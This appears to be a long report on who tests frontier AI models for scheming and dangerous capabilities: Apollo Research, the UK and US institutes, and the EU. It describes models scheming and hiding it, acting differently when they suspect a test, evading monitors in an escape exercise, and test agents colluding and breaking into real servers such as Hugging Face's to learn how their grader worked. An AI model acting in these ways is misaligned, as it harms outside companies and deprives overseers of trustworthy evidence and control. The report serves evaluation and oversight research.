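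Testers vary the scenario to learn what causes the behavior. They might remove the threat of replacement, weaken the instruction to pursue the goal, or give the agent less freedom. If misbehavior becomes rarer without the threat, the threat probably contributed to it.

A grader, usually another language model, then reads the record of each run, including any reasoning the tested model wrote down, which can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. Graders also make errors. UK AISI revised its automated monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

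According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo runs each evaluation 300 times per model, which gives a rate of scheming. A model that never schemes in those runs could still have a true rate of about 1% in that scenario, because a model with that rate would show no scheming in 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Most everyday tasks don't offer the same incentive to scheme, but if they did, a 1% rate would be alarming in a system that handles a million tasks a day.

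### Who runs these tests and what they share

The developers' alignment teams test their models' propensities first. Anthropic relies heavily on automated audits, in which one AI model simulates the user and the environment and steers the conversation toward situations where the tested model might misbehave, and another model scores the transcript. It has released one such tool, Petri, as open source. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* names two outside testers in its alignment assessment, the UK institute and Apollo.

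In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in its models, based partly on its own alignment assessment. It listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

UK AISI has its own tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In one reported round, no model did so unprompted. When the institute presented models with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

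METR's reviews of models' reasoning and of companies' internal agents partly overlap with Apollo's work. Transluce found in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no way to run. Independent researchers also reuse other groups' material. For example, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* uses an Apollo benchmark that labels prompts as tests or ordinary use.

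Scheming tests come from more than one organization, and there is little public sign that the main testers use identical scenarios. They share much more of their software. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) announced that the company was replacing its own testing software with the UK institute's Inspect, partly because converting tests for its partners had been painful. METR has since switched to Inspect too, and Petri also runs on it. A common format makes it easier for one organization to check another's surprising result by rerunning the test, but it also exposes Apollo to any flaw in Inspect.

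Testers can also depend on one company in a less visible way, by using its model to grade transcripts. If several testers use the same company's model, they may all overlook behavior that it rates as harmless. A developer that grades its own model with a closely related one has the same problem.

Employees of Apollo, METR and Transluce also helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, though according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Some of the people who test for scheming are therefore also helping to decide what a good outside audit should look like.

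### Apollo's results

Apollo's December 2024 paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in six kinds of scenario. Typically, the instructions gave the model a goal, and information in the scenario then showed that its developers or users wanted something else. Five of the six models schemed in at least one kind of scenario. The best-known figure is for OpenAI's o1, which, according to Longterm Wiki, kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions after it had schemed. This figure doesn't measure how often o1 schemed in the first place.

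The study showed that models of the time could scheme in controlled settings, but it couldn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. All six models are now long out of date.

Apollo and OpenAI next tested whether training could remove the behavior. In 2025, OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning models to consider written rules against scheming before they acted, a method called deliberative alignment. Apollo then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments that differed from the training material. For o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

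However, the models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer. So they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the test. The trained models also misbehaved in some cases when the researchers made further attempts to provoke them.

Later joint work tracked models during reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as this training goes on, models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. This matters for testing because a model that has learned to infer a grader's preferences may do the same with a safety evaluator's.

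Apollo now focuses on the danger that a model will try to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The 2025 study counted many kinds of secret rule-breaking, so a rate from it wouldn't be comparable with a rate for this narrower behavior.

### When the model suspects a test

In a March note, Apollo Research (2025) reported evaluation awareness in some leading models, especially versions of Claude. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of ethics. When Apollo showed the model transcripts of real tests and asked about their purpose, the model almost always identified them as alignment tests.

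Rates of evaluation awareness rose quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* gives Apollo's figures for that autumn as 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates of deception, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo couldn't rule out a connection between those low rates and the model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic still considered the model safe, though it called the result an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

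To check for such a connection, Anthropic identified internal patterns that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and suppressed some of them. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, pointed out that some of these interventions moved Sonnet 4.5's behavior back toward that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. That suggests some of the new model's good behavior depended on detecting that a scenario might be fake.

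Apollo gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 when it tested the model in early 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, the model recognized tests so often that Apollo couldn't meaningfully assess its alignment. Withholding a verdict was probably right, but it left Anthropic without a conclusion from one of its two regular outside alignment testers.

In December 2026, the UK institute reported an even higher rate. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

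A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behavior in 96% of runs. Anthropic's figure for the same model is lower, at 43%, partly because its measure is stricter. As cheema explains, an AI investigator examines the model's internal workings and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts only transcripts that score 6 or above, where awareness of a test appears to have shaped a real choice. By this measure, the rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

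The reported rate of test awareness can also depend on how it is counted. An automated auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach, creating a new branch, for instance when the model writes that it is being tested. If the model writes this on only the first of four branches, the tester could report awareness as 100% (it happened on at least one branch), 25% (the average) or 0% (the last branch).

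A simple calculation shows how much awareness could distort a good score. Assume the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Then

r = (1 − a) × u

where r is the measured rate of misbehavior, a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and u is its rate of misbehavior in the other runs. If r is 0.4% and a is 58%, u is about 1%. If a is 96%, u is 10%. The same reassuring score would then be consistent with behavior ten times worse, and only one run in 25 would provide any real evidence.

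Real models follow this pattern less consistently. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told in the prompt that safety researchers were about to review its answers. The Chinese model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse when told the same thing. Awareness of being evaluated can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so a grader who searched the reasoning for signs of suspicion would have found none.

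Even two teams that study the same behavior can disagree about its cause. After the UK institute's cyber test went wrong, both the institute and Anthropic investigated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, but they differed on whether newer models did better because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation. If only one team had investigated, readers might never have learned that the explanation was in doubt.

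Making scenarios more realistic has helped only a little so far. Longterm Wiki summarizes research by Igor Ivanov in which rewriting scheming scenarios lowered the estimated probability that they were tests from 90–98% to 80–90%. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that small inconsistencies, such as a tool returning implausible data, can reveal that a scenario is a test.

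Another approach is to look inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without access to models' internals, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine training, including earlier versions of the model and the rewards it received. It has begun to do some of this in a four-month project inside OpenAI.

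### Less to read in the reasoning

Graders have a related problem, because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified subjects out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

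The institute also told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it was following instructions, so the result measures its ability to escape and is not evidence that it would try to on its own.

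UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as a problem for overseeing models in use, where one AI commonly reviews another's actions and reasoning. The results also matter for scheming tests because graders rely on the same two kinds of evidence. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

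### Are the scenarios contrived?

Some critics doubt that a model's behavior in an invented scenario reveals much about its behavior elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make this case against tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In a typical question, the model reads a single paragraph saying that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would instead find a mention of the upgrade among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, and would have to work out what it meant.

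Apollo's tests avoid part of this criticism because the model acts instead of answering a question. But their designers still have to present the model with a conflict within a short run, which may make the situation look staged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that most benchmarks assume behavior carries over from test situations to real ones, an assumption that evaluation awareness makes harder to defend.

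A broader criticism came from within the UK institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compared research on scheming with the 1970s experiments that tried to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had been too ready to see human traits in animals, had relied heavily on anecdotes and had lacked a strong theory. The comparison fits parts of Apollo's 2024 study, where some instructions told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, so what the model then did could be called obedience. Apollo answered that a few models occasionally schemed without such a strong instruction. This weakens the objection but leaves far fewer cases as evidence.

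The charge that the tests reflect one school of thought is harder to answer. Most of them check whether a model secretly works against its developers, a danger that AI safety researchers had discussed for years before any model was capable of it. Mythos 5's behavior in the UK incident was different. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in reconstructions of the test, the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The original behavior appeared in a hacking test, and a scenario about secretly plotting against developers might never have produced it.

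The same investigation also addresses the objection that the scenarios are contrived. Mythos 5 often attacked even in scenarios where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A model's belief that a scenario is fake may therefore be an excuse it would also use in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

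This reply works better for bad results than for good ones. Misbehavior in an artificial test shows that a model will misbehave under some conditions, including conditions it may wrongly believe it is in. Good behavior might only show that the model recognized the test. The testers also don't always find what they fear. The UK institute looked for unprompted sabotage and reported none, which would be surprising if it had designed its tests only to confirm one theory.

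### Apollo's business

Apollo asks its clients to pay a fair market price, unlike METR, which takes no payment for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it bars employees with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its findings. Outside its contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

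These rules address the most obvious ways of buying a result, but not a paid evaluator's interest in repeat business. They also don't cover pooled industry money, such as Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund.

Apollo Research adopted the rules before it became a for-profit company. It said it converted because demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It set up a separate product team and introduced new governance arrangements to protect its mission. It now sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents.

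A company that sells monitoring has a commercial reason to emphasize that agents might misbehave, while a company that developers pay for evaluations has a reason not to upset them. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out. A developer could also buy both services. The published conflict-of-interest rules cover grants, investments and payment for evaluations, but not sales of Watcher to a developer that Apollo is testing. No public evidence suggests that either incentive has changed a result.

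Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that its scheming research had shifted from evaluating current models to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future ones. Evaluations are now its second priority because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. That is a reasonable choice for a research group, but a developer that has relied on Apollo alone for evidence on deception might need to find another tester.

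## Government institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Because Apollo has turned away from testing current models, Anthropic depends more on its other regular outside tester for alignment, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has no clients or donors to please, but its budget comes from ministers. Like most private evaluators, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

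### What the British institute has that private evaluators lack

In mid-2026 UK AISI had, by its own account, £66 million a year (about $88 million). METR, by comparison, sought about $15 million for all its work that year. The institute also had more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. In October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years of the institute's existing budget.

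Even with this much money, the institute can't match AI companies' salaries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined.

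A government evaluator can also use secret information. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2024, notes that the detailed threat models needed to judge whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. The institute works with Britain's security agencies and recruits from them. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A nonprofit can also hire former officials, but it would rarely see current intelligence.

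Political influence helps the British institute get access to models. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

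### Two years of results

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report brings together tests of more than 30 AI systems, including models released up to October 2025. AISI found rapid improvement in every area it tested:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
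| Simplified steps toward a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts (2022) | About 60% above experts |

The experts in the last row scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better would have scored about 61%. The self-copying tasks were simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world. The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself without being told to.

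The institute also got past the safeguards of every system it tested, using what it calls universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Some were much harder to find than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. Differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, and the institute concluded that developers' effort mattered most.

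One result bears on the dispute over novices in biology. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from chances, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

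The institute also reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These findings sound more worrying than Active Site's trial, in which AI made no clear difference to the core tasks, but outsiders can't tell whether the results conflict because the institute's report omits the number of participants and the success rate without AI. The link between heavy use and success is also weak evidence that the model helped, since the most determined people may have both used it more and worked harder in other ways.

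These figures are more than a year old, and the AI Security Institute has since updated some of them, including its estimate of how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, it puts two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, so a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare after a test of a closed model first reveals a danger.

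### Inspect

The institute wrote software called Inspect to run its tests. An evaluator supplies the tasks, chooses the model's tools and instructions, and sets a rule for marking the results. Inspect then gives the model the tasks, records what the model does and applies the rule, which may involve using another model to grade an answer. The institute made the code public, and METR, Apollo and Anthropic's Petri tool use it.

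Sharing software is less risky than sharing questions. Anyone can read Inspect's code, and an evaluator who distrusts it can run the same tasks on a different program and compare the scores, as METR did when it switched. An error in the answer key is much harder to catch this way, because both programs would mark every model against the same wrong answer.

The institute keeps its most sensitive questions private. Its biology and chemistry sets have more than 280 open-ended questions each, and language models grade the answers using criteria that specialists wrote. The institute compares these grades with human ones, but outsiders can't check the questions or the grading. Open code also doesn't determine what score should count as dangerous. The institute said in 2024 that it wanted to define such thresholds in advance and had begun work on them.

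Two testers who use the same software and questions can still get different results if one spends more time improving the tools and instructions it gives the model. When the institute spent two weeks doing this for one model, the model's success rate on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

### The American center

The US center was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

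CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the May agreements built on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Department's directives.

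A month later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for the most capable models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and relies on developers to cooperate. According to Defense One (2026), agencies including NIST develop classified benchmarks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.

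The center plays a fairly modest part in this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on the center's existing evaluations. However, an intelligence agency decides which models the framework covers. In Britain, one institute does both the public testing and much of the work that draws on secret information.

The American framework is hard to assess because the government has kept it secret. Officials finalized it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that it was still unpublished in mid-October, calls it a de facto licensing system, and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

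*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued before the order that a review designed with the companies under review would lack independence, and that a review without consequences isn't real oversight. It also cited industry sources who told the New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" the center. The new agreements in May count somewhat against that description, but the center's budget of $10 million is small. The British institute's experience with Zero Energy, which took five months to build, suggests that the center could afford to develop little testing of that kind by itself.

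### The European Commission's legal power

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission can test a model even if its developer objects. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market to check that a developer is obeying the law or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

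The Commission has prepared for this partly by hiring outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio. No evaluation under the new power appears to have been published yet. If the Commission relies on these contractors when it uses the power, it will gain access to models that companies might have preferred to keep closed, but it will test them with methods from evaluators whose work those companies already cite. The law makes access less dependent on companies' goodwill but does not by itself increase the number of people who can write a good virology test.

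### New names and new work

Both national institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle (2025) listed these risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics saw a turn toward the military. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, AI Now Institute cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that using advanced models for national security carried its own risks.

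The British institute's testing changed less than this suggests. Its 2024 priorities already included chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and its team on social effects had started to consider crime. After the renaming, it still studied whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions and how many people turn to AI for emotional support. It also expanded its research on alignment and on controlling models that may not be trustworthy, neither of which fits a narrow definition of security.

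A bigger change came in 2026, prompted more by the models than by politics. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models, so testing a finished model shortly before release can't catch them. The institute therefore plans to work with developers on practices for the development stage, which could later become formal standards.

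The American mandate changed more. According to NIST, the institute's purpose under President Biden was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. Under its present mandate, the center must focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess rival countries' models, look for hidden malicious behavior in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

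Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less concerned. In a statement that MacKenzie published when the name changed, he described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. He was right that the testing would continue, but its emphasis has shifted. The center's recent public assessments include two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which it can assess without an agreement with their developers because anyone can download the weights. NIST also describes an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

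The word "demonstrable" could matter most for scheming, because a model's secret intention to undermine its developer may be hard to demonstrate, unlike a virus protocol, at least until the model acts. The mandate mentions covert behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems. The center has studied some misbehavior by AI agents, including cheating in evaluations, but a developer that wants a government test for hidden misalignment would probably have to go to the British institute.

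### Access that a company or government can withdraw

The British institute has no power to make a company cooperate. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records the reply that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

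This arrangement has already failed once, when Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. British access could also depend on the US government. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute, which is the best-funded government evaluator, could lose its early access to American models even if neither the company nor the British government wanted that.

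Access can also be too short to be of much use. In 2024 the institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work took one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, which could include trials with human participants, took several weeks. Its cyber testing of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. AI agents and ready-made test networks have probably sped up the work since 2024, but they can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial, which would not fit even within the 30 days in the American framework.

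It is less clear how much the institutes' staff can see. The Star reports that British researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be true if access varies by company, or if it covers methods but not the details of a particular model.

The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, and it withholds the details of high-risk tests. Secrecy is sensible for a test about anthrax, but it means the public has to trust the institute's judgment on the dangers where mistakes would do the most harm. Parliament has also had some trouble questioning the institute. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed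 for almost two months.

There is little sign so far that ministers have softened the institute's findings. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. This was a weak test of the institute's independence, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was giving a similar warning. A bad result for a company whose investment the government was trying to attract would be a harder test.

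### Joint tests and other countries

The British and American institutes signed a cooperation agreement and began to set up joint testing in 2024. They used some of the same outside tests when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Using the same tests makes it easier to spot a mistake in how one institute ran them, but matching results are weak evidence that the tests measure the right thing.

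Disagreement can be more useful than agreement, as it was when the British institute and Anthropic each investigated the Claude Mythos 5 incident. Joint exercises would be more likely to reveal disagreements if each institute brought some questions the other had not seen.

The two institutes still work together, but their governments have given them different aims. The British institute aims to develop practices that could become formal standards, and names the American center as a partner. The American center has instructions to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome. The two may agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability but disagree about what the developer should have to do in response.

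Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, but a country can have an institute without having tests for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting risks and controlling AI deployment. The review could have missed secret work, and it doesn't count how many countries write their own hazard tests.

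Most of the newer institutes will probably reuse other people's tests, at least at first, because Inspect makes this easy and specialists who could write new tests are scarce. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to share evaluation tools and standard methods, which would help governments that currently cannot check a developer's claims.

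## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and its outside investigator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's real servers. OpenAI investigated and invited METR to study the agents' behavior separately. Both organizations published reports on August 26, and most of what the public knows about the agents comes from these reports.

### The break-in

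The agents were taking ExploitGym, the Berkeley-led test in which models try to exploit known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

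On July 8, some agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and eventually reached dozens of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced a break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. The company made the connection the next day and disclosed it on July 21.

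The agents had little interest in Hugging Face itself. Many of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject such answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI put more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also described their preoccupation with the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read transcripts, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

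OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. Agents then overloaded a shared service until it failed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

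### Why testing before release missed it

Outside evaluators mostly examine models that are nearly ready for release. Even if OpenAI had given them months with every such model, they would not have seen the one that did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn drew the same conclusion in July, writing on X that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported.

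METR had examined agents used inside OpenAI in its pilot assessment in early 2026, but an occasional review can't cover models trained after it, and OpenAI didn't begin the relevant training runs until May and June.

The test also created some of the danger. With its safeguards turned off, a model may be less restricted during a safety test than at any time after release. OpenAI argues that the protections on its public products would have detected the agents' behavior. METR thought the usual cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't investigate this. If both are right, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards could have been a sound decision even though testing it without them was unsafe.

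Testing agents one at a time would also have missed the group's ability and the agents' willingness to cooperate without permission. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some agents risked ruining their own scores to get information for the others.

Anthropic's experience suggests that running more of the usual tests wouldn't have helped much. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic later built a simulation of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behavior was common in a situation that rarely arose. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a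 simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. One such test might have revealed more than thousands of additional runs of the existing tests.

Anthropic has since added tests like this. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the same simulation, but only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right about that, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real company.

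### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, was the first public account of Claude's break-ins. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

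Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR's outside investigation. The company's own first search had missed it.

All four cases happened in test environments from Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the environments in an incident disclosed by Meta and in a separate OpenAI case. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later clarified that its case with Irregular was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in.

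| Incident | Who ran the test environment | How models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI | They broke through the isolation |
| Four incidents at Anthropic | Irregular | Someone had left a connection open by mistake |
| Meta's incident | Irregular | The same fault, according to Irregular |
| OpenAI's separate incident | Irregular | The same fault, according to Irregular |
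| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK institute | UK AI Security Institute | The institute gave it access deliberately |

These incidents therefore shared no single supplier or design, but most involved the same mistaken assumption that the models couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic told Claude this in its instructions, and neither company knew that the connection was open. OpenAI relied on controls that its agents defeated. The UK case was an exception, because the institute knew that its model was online.

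Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario that affected several customers, but Anthropic described a different scenario in each of its first three cases. Both accounts could be accurate if Irregular meant only the scenario with the unlucky company name, but its statement also presents all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. A spokesperson declined to tell The Record whether any other customers had the problem.

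Irregular's role in Google's case is less clear. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests. Irregular's statement doesn't name its customers, so we can't tell from it whether Google's tests used the same environment. Google has reported scores on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but that doesn't establish who ran those tests.

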